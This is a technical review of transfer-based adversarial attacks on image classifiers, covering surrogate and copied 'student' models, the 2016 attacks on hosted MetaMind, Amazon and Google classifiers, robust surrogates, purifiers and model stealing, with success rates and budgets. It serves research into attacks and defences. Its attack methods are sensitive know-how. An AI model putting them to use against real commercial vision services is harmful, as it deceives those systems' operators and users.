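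The agreement was strongest in the centre of the image, where the digits are, and it grew with further rounds of augmentation. Students with lower transfer rates also had fewer pixels where their signs often matched the target's. These results fit the condition, but Papernot and colleagues did not run the same test on an independent surrogate trained on the correct labels. Its signs would presumably also match the target's more often than chance, because both networks would respond to the same pen strokes. The growth over the rounds doesn't rule out this explanation, because a student with more training data also gets better at recognising digits in general.

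Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked only with independent surrogates. They derived a similar condition for a budget that limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. The target's loss then rises by approximately

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x \ell_T\|_2 \, \cos\theta$$

where $\nabla_x \ell_T$ is the gradient of the target's loss and $\theta$ is the angle between this gradient and the surrogate's. The cosine is the share of the full-access effect that the attacker gets. In the example with three fields it is 0.95, compared with 0.71 under the per-field budget, because the attacker now moves each field in proportion to the student's weight and barely touches the third.

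To test this, researchers trained target models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s on 5,900 images, then trained surrogates on 5,900 different images without querying the targets. They used six kinds of model, including SVMs, logistic regression and neural networks. Each kind had a less complex version and a more complex one that could fit its training data more closely. The smaller the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, the closer the transferred attack came to doing as much damage as an attack with full access to the target. The size of the target's gradients, which the choice of surrogate can't change, also mattered. Within each kind of model the researchers could attack directly, the more complex version had larger gradients and was easier to fool.

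They also found that simple surrogates were better on average. When they retrained a complex surrogate on a fresh sample of digits, its loss at a given point could change a lot. An attacker searching for a high point of such a loss is likely to find one that exists only because of the particular training sample, and the target won't share it. Simple surrogates have smoother and more stable losses. Attacks built on them transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images, so an attacker could fool the target with a small set of digits and no access to it.

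The main findings held for Android malware detection, where the attacker could add up to 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to a malicious app. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, resisted the malware attack much better than the attack on digits. They have no useful gradient, so the condition doesn't strictly apply to them, yet small changes to the digits fooled them easily. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will probably cross some threshold like this in every tree, whereas the malware attack changed only a few features.

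An attacker can't measure how well a student's gradients align with those of a real black-box target, because that would require access to the target's gradients. The findings on complexity suggest that a more complex student may match more of the target's answers but have less reliable gradients.

### Shared directions and close boundaries

The surrogate's direction need not be the best one for the target, because many other directions also work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted them in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Their method uses the fact that there are $k$ mutually perpendicular directions along which the gradient's component is $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its full length. In a linear model, if a step straight along the gradient would cross the boundary using a fifth of the budget, there are 25 mutually perpendicular directions that each cross it using the whole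 budget.

One experiment on MNIST allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 5, which is about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. For one pair of fully connected networks, an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, only 15 directions fooled the surrogate and about 2 of them also fooled the target, but random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time.

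They then measured how far apart the boundaries of different models lie. Starting from a test digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached a neural network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first, so a change of length 5 will usually cross both. The boundaries were also close together in other directions. Moving from a digit toward the nearest digit of another class, for instance, they reached a logistic regression's boundary after a distance of about 4, and the boundaries of an SVM and a neural network were less than 1 away from it. Learning the same task was enough to put the models' boundaries in nearly the same places, even though none of them had learned from another's answers.

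Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models. Two models can therefore be accurate and vulnerable without sharing their adversarial examples. Whether they share them depends partly on the data. For some data, the attacker doesn't even need a student, because under certain conditions, moving an input along the difference between the average images of two classes provably fools several types of simple models.

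### Features that any model would learn

One explanation for why separately trained models have close decision boundaries goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. As the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) presents it, models that behave almost linearly learn similar functions, so perturbing an input in a direction that fools one model will often fool others.

Another explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that data contain features that are predictive but fragile, and that any model trained on the data will learn them. Imagine that a faint texture appears in most photographs of cats but few of dogs. A person would overlook it, but using it helps a classifier label the training photographs correctly. An attacker can erase the texture, or add one typical of dogs, by changing each pixel very slightly. Every classifier that relies on the texture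 will make the same mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a similar argument about "weak features".

The feature account, the near-linear account and the evidence on boundaries all give reason to expect transfer from an independent surrogate trained on similar data, without a student. Only the explanation Papernot and colleagues gave for their own attack, that the student learned the target's boundaries from its answers, depends on copying. The explanations are compatible, and the example with three fields shows how copying could help. Suppose the weights 1.6, −1.2 and −0.1 belong to an independent surrogate, and the target's weight of 0.5 on the third field comes from a peculiarity of its owner's data. The independent surrogate lowers the target's margin by 0.75. A student that learned the peculiarity from the target's answers would have the correct sign for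 the third weight and lower the margin by 1.05. Copying would help only for inputs whose margin lies between those two values. It should therefore matter most for targets that differ from other people's models, and least for a standard classifier trained on public images.

### The dispute over robust surrogates

Adversarial training defends a model by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It makes the model more robust (harder to fool within a given budget) and changes its gradients. Robust surrogates are therefore a useful test of the explanations above, but recent results on them appear to conflict.

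Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that robust models make stronger surrogates. They used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, or 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Their attack averages the surrogate's gradients over copies of each photograph at 20 brightness levels.

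Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum found no clear correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the strength of its attacks in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first posted in November 2025). They ran nine attacks, limiting perturbations to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and took their robust models from RobustBench, a public collection.

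The finding of no correlation is narrower than it sounds, because it compares robust surrogates only with one another. Fenaux and his coauthors ranked the robust CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted an attack with full access, picked ten from across the ranking, and used each to attack the other robust models. Depending on the attack, the correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With ten surrogates, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be chance, so a moderate link remains possible. Awad's group asked a different question, whether robust surrogates beat ordinary ones, and the other paper has data on that too:

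| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues, 16/255: accuracy the target has left | Fenaux and colleagues, 4/255: points of accuracy the target loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 32.88% | 33.21 |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 26.58% | 8.16 |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 48.09% | 1.70 |
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 13.16% | 4.22 |

Stronger attacks have lower numbers in the middle column and higher numbers in the right one. The right column gives ImageNet averages over the nine attacks, and its robust surrogate comes from the middle of the ranking. Both groups found robust surrogates better against robust targets. They disagree about ordinary targets, where Awad and colleagues found robust surrogates somewhat better and Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. The CIFAR-10 results follow the same pattern as the right column, since ordinary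 targets lost 71.43 points when attacked through ordinary surrogates and 20.85 when attacked through a robust one.

The budget probably explains much of this. Under the condition for transfer, four times the budget overcomes four times the margin, so a surrogate whose gradients are only loosely aligned with the target's can fail at 4/255 and succeed at 16/255. The strength of the defence may also matter. Awad's group trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255, an eighth of their attack budget, whereas RobustBench rates its ImageNet models at 4/255.

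In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran a plain attack of many small gradient steps on ImageNet classifiers. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, examples from one robust surrogate fooled ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. The two robust surrogates had different architectures, so the drop from 78.5% to 5.6% isn't due to the budget alone.

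These figures also don't reproduce the large advantage of ordinary surrogates at 4/255. In Wang's tests, the plain attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary architectures 2.8% of the time at that budget, and the best of seven attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time. Similarity between surrogate and target may explain the difference. Fenaux and colleagues took all their ordinary ImageNet models, both surrogates and targets, from one standard software library, and Awad's group noticed that attacks made on ordinary models transfer well to closely related models, such as a larger version of the same architecture.

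Wang and colleagues distrust all results at 16/255. They argue that changes this large can damage an image's content, so that models fail without sharing any particular weakness. But size alone can't explain the results, because the same attack achieved little with the ordinary ResNet-50 at the same limit. Robust surrogates must change the image in different directions than the ordinary one does.

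Awad's group suggest an explanation, based on mapping which pixels mattered most to an ordinary and a robust version of one network. In a photograph of an ostrich, the important pixels for the robust version lay on the head, body and legs. For the ordinary version, they were scattered over the feathers and the background. A change that disrupts the ostrich's visible shape should therefore fool many models, especially other robust ones. A few pictures are weak evidence for this. If this explanation is right, the feature account needs amending, because shared features make an example transfer whether or not those features are fragile.

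Results from one of the nine attacks support the idea that the surrogate and target should be of the same type. This attack trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it, which Fenaux and coauthors suspect may undo the robust training. With a robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 85.91 points, about four times the average for all nine attacks.

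None of these three groups attacked through a student, but their results still matter for attacks that do. A student trained in the ordinary way is likely to act like any other surrogate without robust training, even if its target is robust. Against a robust target, an independent surrogate with robust training might therefore work better than a student without it.

### Weaknesses shared within a family of defences

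Looking beyond individual surrogates, Wang and colleagues mainly argue that defences with the same goal end up with the same remaining weaknesses, so an attacker who beats one can often beat the rest.

Their strongest evidence concerns purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before it reaches the classifier. Some purifiers blur or compress the image, while others use a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to add noise and then produce a clean version. The researchers built adversarial examples through one fast diffusion purifier and tested them on eight others at a perturbation size of 4/255. The examples succeeded 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, depending on the purifier, and about 79% on average. (The published average of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier.) A plain attack that ignored the purifiers averaged about 16%.

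The attacker in this experiment had a great advantage, since every purifier was paired with the same ResNet-50 classifier and the attacker had full access to it. Wang and colleagues reply that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee success. Examples built through a simple blur filter fooled one diffusion purifier 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for examples built through the diffusion purifier. This shows that the choice of purifier matters, but they did not test how much of the 79% would remain if the attacker had to guess the classifier too.

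Examples transferred much less often between robust classifiers with different architectures. At the same budget, those built on one fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. These targets are hard to fool even with full access, which gave success rates of only 14.2% to 42.0%. To compare defences of different strengths, Wang's group divided the transfer rate by the success rate of an attack with full access to the target. By that measure, robust classifiers were more vulnerable to examples built on other robust classifiers than to those built on ordinary ones.

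The researchers also applied this measure to models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model contains an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers for the language model. The researchers swapped in different encoders and left the rest of the system unchanged. Examples built on one robust encoder made the system with another robust encoder answer wrongly 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for an attacker with full access to the second system. Examples built on the ordinary encoder almost never worked against the robust ones. All the encoders had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

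## The 2016 experiments on hosted classifiers

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers on three commercial platforms, first MetaMind and then Amazon and Google. Each company let customers upload labelled data, trained a model on it automatically, and then answered queries. The researchers uploaded MNIST digits to their own accounts and attacked the resulting models. They knew the training data because they had supplied it, but not the architecture, the parameters or the training method. They told all three companies what they had found.

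### Digits on MetaMind

MetaMind took 36 hours to train a network on 50,000 digits. It held back a tenth of the images and reported an accuracy of 94.97% on them. That is poor for MNIST, but customers could not adjust the training.

The researchers attacked MetaMind's classifier using two students. One student's training set started from 150 MNIST test images, and it reached 81.20% accuracy. The other's started from the hand-drawn digits, and it reached 67.00%. The researchers used the fast gradient sign method on each student to alter all 10,000 MNIST test images, then sent the altered images to MetaMind. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the transfer rate was 84.24% for the first student and 78.72% for the second. Although the second student was about 14 points less accurate, its transfer rate was less than 6 points lower.

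The wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes. At a budget of 0.25, MetaMind's network classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and at larger budgets it classified most digits of any kind as 4s or 8s. Papernot and colleagues guessed that networks assign inputs to these two classes more easily. The attack still works for someone who wants any misclassification, but is little use for making the network classify a 3 as a 5.

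The transfer rate also includes digits that the network would have misread without an attack, which for MetaMind was about 5% of them. Correcting for this makes little difference. Even if all of those digits stayed wrong, the first student's examples still made the network misread about 83% of the digits it had read correctly.

The size of the budget is a bigger problem. At 0.3 per pixel, people can still read the digits, as the researchers say, but the changes are obvious. Transfer also falls quickly as the budget shrinks. Against a network the researchers trained on their own machine, the transfer rate was 85.22% at a budget of 0.5 and only 22.35% at 0.25.

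The researchers also built adversarial examples with an earlier method of their own, which ranks pixels by how much each one helps the attack and changes only the highest-ranked ones. Changing 56 of the 784 pixels by the full range gave an average transfer rate of 14.70% across their student architectures, and changing 224 pixels gave 55.53%. A high transfer rate required a large total change to the image, whether the attacker spread that change thinly or concentrated it in some of the pixels.

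### Traffic signs and the accuracy of the student

The February paper opens with a stop sign that a network mistook for a yield sign. This example comes from a separate experiment, in which Papernot and colleagues attacked a network they had trained themselves rather than a hosted one. They trained it on 35,000 photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, then attacked it as if they couldn't see inside. They trained three students from 500 or 1,000 seed photographs. With a budget of 0.3, the transfer rates ranged from 64.24% to 69.03%. Six rounds from 1,000 seeds require 64,000 labels, nearly twice the number of images used to train the target, although only the seeds have to be real photographs.

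At budgets below 0.3, examples transferred better between traffic sign models than between digit models. The researchers attributed this to the number of inputs. A sign image consists of 3,072 numbers and a digit image of 784, so the same change to each number adds up to almost four times as much for a sign. The budgets are also on different scales, because the researchers had divided the sign images' pixel values by their standard deviation. For signs, a budget of 0.3 therefore means 0.3 standard deviations rather than 30% of the brightness range. That may be why the altered stop sign looks normal and the altered digits don't.

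The student with 500 seeds was 60.12% accurate and the other two were each 71.42% accurate, yet its adversarial examples transferred at least as well as theirs. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a student's accuracy does not correlate strongly with its transfer rate. Three students are too few to show that, and the group's comparison of nine student architectures on MNIST seems to contradict it, since the correlation there works out to 0.88.

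Most of that correlation comes from the three students without convolutional layers, which had the lowest accuracies and the lowest transfer rates. Five other students had convolutional layers but not the target's exact design. Their accuracies ranged from 75% to 79% and their transfer rates from 61% to 66%, with no clear link between the two. So an attacker gains little by refining a reasonable student, but choosing a design poorly suited to the task lowers the transfer rate.

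### Amazon and Google

For the attacks on Amazon and Google, Papernot and colleagues again uploaded MNIST and left the settings at their defaults. Amazon's model got 92.17% of the test digits right and Google's about 92%. The researchers started each attack with 100 MNIST test images and trained both a neural network and a logistic regression as students. The table gives the transfer rates for 10,000 altered test images at a budget of 0.3.

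| Queries | Amazon, network student | Amazon, logistic regression student | Google, network student | Google, logistic regression student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with alternating step and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The abstracts of both 2016 papers give the figures for logistic regression students after 800 queries. According to Amazon's documentation, its service also trained logistic regressions, so student and target were the same kind of model, which explains why the attack on Amazon went so well. This can't be the only reason the logistic regression student did better than the network students. It was also ahead on Google's service, whose method the researchers never found out, and the network students had overtaken it on both services by 6,400 queries. A logistic regression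 probably needs fewer examples to learn something useful.

Amazon's model was also easy to attack because it was a logistic regression. Goodfellow's argument that many small changes add up is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for neural networks. If the surrogate gets many of the gradient's signs right, changing each pixel by 0.3 will move the model's weighted sums a long way.

### The missing comparison

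Papernot and colleagues attacked the three services only with examples built on students. They didn't compare these with examples built on an independent surrogate, so it is unknown how much of the 96.19% misclassification rate came from copying Amazon's model.

The May paper contains something close to this control, in an experiment designed for another purpose. The researchers split the MNIST training images into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 and, for each kind of model they studied, trained one model on each set. They then tested each model's adversarial examples on the other four of its kind. None of these models was trained on another's outputs. At a budget of 0.3, the same as in the hosted attacks, examples transferred more than 94% of the time between every pair of logistic regressions and at least 49% of the time between neural networks. Examples transferred less often among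 support vector machines, among decision trees and among nearest-neighbour classifiers.

For Amazon, this comparison counts against the idea that copying made the attack stronger. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with a student trained on 800 of its answers, but examples transferred about as well between logistic regressions trained independently. That left little room for copying to raise the success rate. Its advantage was that the student needed only 100 real digits, while each independent model had 10,000 labeled ones.

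The gap is larger for networks. The lowest rate between independent networks was 49%, while the students reached 84.24% and 78.72% on MetaMind. Copying might account for part of that difference, but MetaMind's network had poor accuracy and may simply have been easier to fool than the networks in the control.

The researchers also tested transfer between different kinds of model. They trained one model of each of the five kinds on all 50,000 training images, and added a sixth classifier that took a majority vote of the five. They recorded the transfer rates in a matrix with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target.

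| Target | Share of adversarial examples it got wrong |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the surrogate |
| Support vector machine | 91.43% of those built on the logistic regression |
| Majority vote of the five models | up to 44.14%, for those built on the logistic regression |
| Neural network | 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the surrogate |

The logistic regression was a very good surrogate for other simple models. The decision tree, for example, misclassified 87.42% of the examples built on the regression. This fits what Demontis and colleagues later found about simple surrogates. It also means that an attacker who doesn't know the target's type can still do well, unless the target is a neural network or a nearest-neighbour classifier, the two types that best resisted examples built on other types of model.

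The rates need careful interpretation because the attacks differed in strength. The attack on the decision tree finds a nearby leaf with a different label and changes only the pixels tested on the way there. It altered the digits about a tenth as much as the other attacks did, and the researchers had no way to scale it up. That may explain some of the lowest rates. A rate of 0.82% may show no effect at all, since even a good network misreads roughly one clean digit in a hundred. With only one model of each kind, the highest rate in a range may come from examples built on the target itself, which would not be transfer.

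### Forcing a chosen answer

In all these experiments, any wrong answer counted as a success, so the attacks are called untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, so "target" in that term means an answer, not a model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2016) compared the two kinds of attack on much larger models, using only independent surrogates.

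The researchers took five public networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, so their rates exclude errors the networks made before the attack. They used a standard optimiser to alter the photographs against one network, then tested the altered versions on the others. The typical change was about 23 of the 255 brightness steps, or 0.09 on the scale used for MNIST.

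Examples built on one network made another give a wrong answer 61% to 95% of the time, but made it give the attacker's chosen answer only 0% to 4% of the time. Allowing a larger change to the input didn't help.

To see why, Liu and colleagues altered one photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, the gradient of VGG-16 and a random one, and mapped how each network classified the results. The region of correct answers had nearly the same outline for all five networks, so an image just outside it on one network is usually outside it on the others. Further out, the networks disagreed about the label. No map contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most labels an attacker might choose did not appear at all. One photograph isn't much evidence, but the maps are consistent with both sets of rates.

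They also found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular, with cosines close to zero. This seems to contradict the condition for transfer, since a surrogate with such a gradient shouldn't be able to lower the target's margin. Two things could resolve the contradiction. First, an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 would therefore look like zero in a table but be around seven times the chance level. Second, the optimiser takes 100 steps and computes a new gradient at each, so the gradient at the original photograph is a poor predictor of the final image.

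Their remedy for the failure of chosen answers was to attack several surrogates at once. If $p_i(y^* \mid x^*)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen answer $y^*$ for the altered image $x^*$, the attacker looks for an image that minimises

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, p_i(y^* \mid x^*)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and were all equal in these experiments. An image that several networks take for a sea lion is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one of them. Liu and colleagues built examples on four of the networks and tested them on the fifth:

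| Network left out and attacked | Gave the chosen answer | Gave any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

The two columns come from separate attacks. The attack aimed at a chosen answer changed the images by about 30 brightness steps, and the other changed them by about 17. The ResNets gave the chosen answer most often, probably because the surrogates for each one always included the other two. GoogLeNet and VGG-16 had no surrogates of similar design, so their results better indicate how well an attack would work on a target of unknown design.

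Clarifai, a company that sold image classification, provided such a target. Unlike Papernot's group, Liu and colleagues knew nothing about the training data, and even the labels were unfamiliar, because Clarifai didn't use ImageNet's classes. They sent it 400 altered photographs. Most of those built to cause any error did so, though the paper gives no exact rate. Others were built to get a chosen label, and Clarifai returned labels close to it for 18% of those made with the group of surrogates and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. Many of the rest were still misclassified, since 76% of the first set and 57% of the second got labels unrelated to the picture. In one success, a photograph of rose hips altered using the surrogates to be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist monument, got labels that included "Buddha" and "temple".

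Each rate is based on 100 photographs and on the researchers' own judgement of which labels were close enough. The results still show that an attacker could use free public models to mislead a commercial service without querying it to train a copy. Nobody trained a student on Clarifai's outputs, so the results don't show whether one would have worked better.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cited the 18% as a reason to do without surrogates. They instead estimated the target's gradient from its answers to slightly altered copies of the image. On an ImageNet network that returned all its probabilities, with a perturbation budget of 0.05, the attack forced a chosen answer for 99.2% of images, using a median of 11,550 queries per image. When the network returned only labels, the attack worked for 90% of images, but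 the median rose to 2.7 million queries. These results can't be fairly compared with the Clarifai result, because the researchers knew the full list of classes and could query as often as they liked. They also demonstrated the attack on a real service, Google Cloud Vision, which labelled an altered photograph of skiers "dog".

Ilyas and colleagues also distinguished Google Cloud Vision from the Google service that Papernot's group attacked in 2016. Cloud Vision is a finished product that Google trained on its own large collection of images, while the service Papernot's group attacked trained a model on whatever the customer uploaded.

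### Later tests on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran large-scale attacks on finished products of this kind, the image services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They fine-tuned or trained their surrogates on ImageNet photographs from ten classes, without using the services' answers, and combined different surrogates with nine methods of building adversarial examples. The table shows the services' average results against attacks built on ResNet surrogates.

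| Service | Missed the correct label | Returned the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition (Amazon) | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's second figure can be higher than its first because these services return several labels per image, and the wrong label may appear alongside the right one. It is also easier to score well in the second column than on Liu's test, because there were only ten classes and any wrong label from the surrogate counted as the chosen label, even if the attack had not aimed for it.

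These rates are far below the 79% to 98% reached against the hosted digit classifiers, but the lack of a surrogate trained to copy the target is only one of many possible reasons. The services were larger models, trained on data the attacker had never seen, and the averages include attacks designed to make the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Some attacks did better than average. The fast gradient sign method, the crude single-step attack that Papernot's group had used, was among the best at causing errors and caused more of them than its many-step version.

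Accuracy was a poor predictor of transfer here too. Surrogates that started from weights trained on all of ImageNet were about 5 percentage points more accurate than those trained from scratch. Their adversarial examples caused slightly fewer errors on the services, but the services returned the surrogate's wrong label slightly more often. Mao and colleagues took this as a sign that "similarity" between surrogate and target is hard to define, since a more similar surrogate should have done better on both measures.

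The experiments' most awkward finding for this line of work came from an attack that used no gradients. The attack raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images caused errors 39.1% of the time on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon, well above the averages for the gradient attacks. Many of the errors on these services seem to come simply from how much the image was changed.

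Unfortunately, Papernot and colleagues report no test of the hosted models with random changes of the same size. Random noise probably doesn't explain the result on MetaMind, since Szegedy's digit network still classified about half of the digits correctly under much stronger noise. Liu's group ran this test on their ImageNet networks, and noise was significantly less effective than the attacks. The Amazon and Google models already misread about 8% of clean digits, and it is unknown how many more they would have misread with noise alone.

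## What the student inherits and what it does not

The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google succeeded, but without an independent surrogate for comparison nobody can tell how much the copying contributed. A fair test needs two surrogates with the same architecture, starting weights and training inputs. One learns from the target's answers and the other from the correct labels. The experimenter builds adversarial examples on both, using the same method and the same perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and submits them to the target. Copying then contributes the difference between the two transfer rates:

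$$\Delta = \text{transfer}(\text{student} \to \text{target}) - \text{transfer}(\text{independent surrogate} \to \text{target})$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the student has picked up only weaknesses that any model of the task would have, and the attacker gains nothing from copying except not having to label data.

One reason to expect a small $\Delta$ when the target returns only labels is that, on ordinary inputs, the two training sets differ only where the target is wrong. For Amazon's digit classifier, that would be about 8 labels in 100. Artificial queries can reveal more about the target, because it must assign a class even to a badly distorted digit. Soft labels reveal still more, since they differ from the correct labels on every input.

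### Comparisons with independent models

The closest published experiment reverses the attack, building adversarial images on the target and testing them on the student. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the teacher, the model whose outputs a student learns to reproduce. The researchers trained one smaller ResNet-18 independently and distilled several others from the teacher. Adversarial images built on the teacher fooled the independent ResNet-18 44.2% of the time and the distilled ones 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. In a further check, the independent and distilled models had similar error rates, which the researchers took as evidence that distillation hadn't simply made the students easier to fool with any attack.

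Distillation added 4 to 8 percentage points to a rate that was already 44%. The effect vanished when the teacher was a vision transformer, a network built very differently from a ResNet. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could easily run into the same problem. Two of the distillation methods also match the teacher's internal features, which no outside attacker can see.

If distillation brings the gradients of the student and teacher closer together, it should help attacks transfer from either model to the other. Under the condition that Demontis and colleagues derived, transfer depends on the angle between the two gradients, which is the same whichever model the attacker starts from. The size of the gain could still differ, because it also depends on the gradients and margins of the model under attack.

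Other evidence comes from research on proving that a model was stolen. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced adversarial examples that transfer from a model to its copies but not to independently trained models. The owner trains copies and independent models, then searches for inputs that maximize the difference between the two groups' outputs. If a suspected model fails on those inputs in the same way as the original, it is probably a copy.

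If some inputs fool a model and its copies but not independently trained models, then copies inherit some weaknesses that independent models lack. But the owner has to search for these inputs, using full access to the original and a collection of both copies and independent models. Ordinary adversarial examples often lie where the decision boundaries of copies and independent models coincide, so the owner can't use them to tell the two apart.

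### Matching answers without matching weaknesses

A student that reproduced its target exactly could inherit all of the target's weaknesses, but students rarely come close. Stanton and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student is large enough to match them perfectly. They investigated whether the training procedure prevents the student from matching the teacher even on the original training data. When the student and teacher have the same architecture, the mismatch can make the student more accurate than its teacher.

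*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly corrects this account by comparing each distilled student's fidelity with that of a student trained on labels with the same amount of data. Across several datasets and dataset sizes, students that agreed more with their teacher also gained more accuracy from distillation, though fidelity never reached 100%. The researchers suggest that this agreement may cause the gain on small datasets.

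Nor do copies of one target necessarily agree with one another. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, trained a student on a target's answers and made thousands of variants of it by randomly switching off a few of its units. They then compared the variants $h$ with a reference model $h_0$ on $n$ inputs, using two measures:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_h \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

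Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the reference. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with it. Suppose 25 variants classify 100 X-rays, and each variant disagrees with the reference on three X-rays where all the other variants agree with it. The discrepancy is 3% and the ambiguity is 75%.

Their results on chest X-rays were much like this. The variants kept a fidelity of about 96% to the target and a discrepancy below 4.4%, but the ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, rising as the researchers switched off more units. With 5,000 variants in each set, even a rare disagreement counts towards ambiguity, so the highest figures are less alarming than they seem. The variants were also perturbed versions of one student rather than separately trained copies. Still, an attacker has only one of the many students that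 would fit the target's answers about equally well, and can't tell from fidelity which of that student's individual decisions the target shares. Baltz and colleagues did not test whether adversarial examples transfer.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, tested this and found that fidelity and transfer do not always rise together. They copied an ordinary neural network and a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. At each of ten time steps, each pixel sends the spiking network a pulse with a probability equal to the pixel's brightness. Because the pulses are random, the network can give different answers to the same image.

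The researchers attacked both targets using only labels, with at most 102,400 queries, and built adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 64/255, or about 0.25. The table gives some results on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Most rows use the 2016 augmentation method, while those marked "random classes" use a method that pushes each query towards randomly chosen classes.

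| Data and query method | Target | Fidelity on test images | Examples that changed the target's answer | Examples that got the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 2016 method | Ordinary | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2016 method | Spiking | 77.8% | 54.4% | 5.7% |
| MNIST, random classes | Ordinary | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| MNIST, random classes | Spiking | 91.3% | 69.4% | 15.4% |
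| MNIST, 2016 method | Ordinary | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, 2016 method | Spiking | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| MNIST, 2016 method, majority of five answers | Spiking | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the 2016 method produced students that copied the spiking and ordinary networks equally well, but the examples built on those students worked much better against the ordinary network. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and query method, the examples produced the attacker's chosen answer clearly less often on the spiking network in five, about equally often in six and more often in one. On CIFAR-10, the students copied both targets too poorly for the comparison to mean much.

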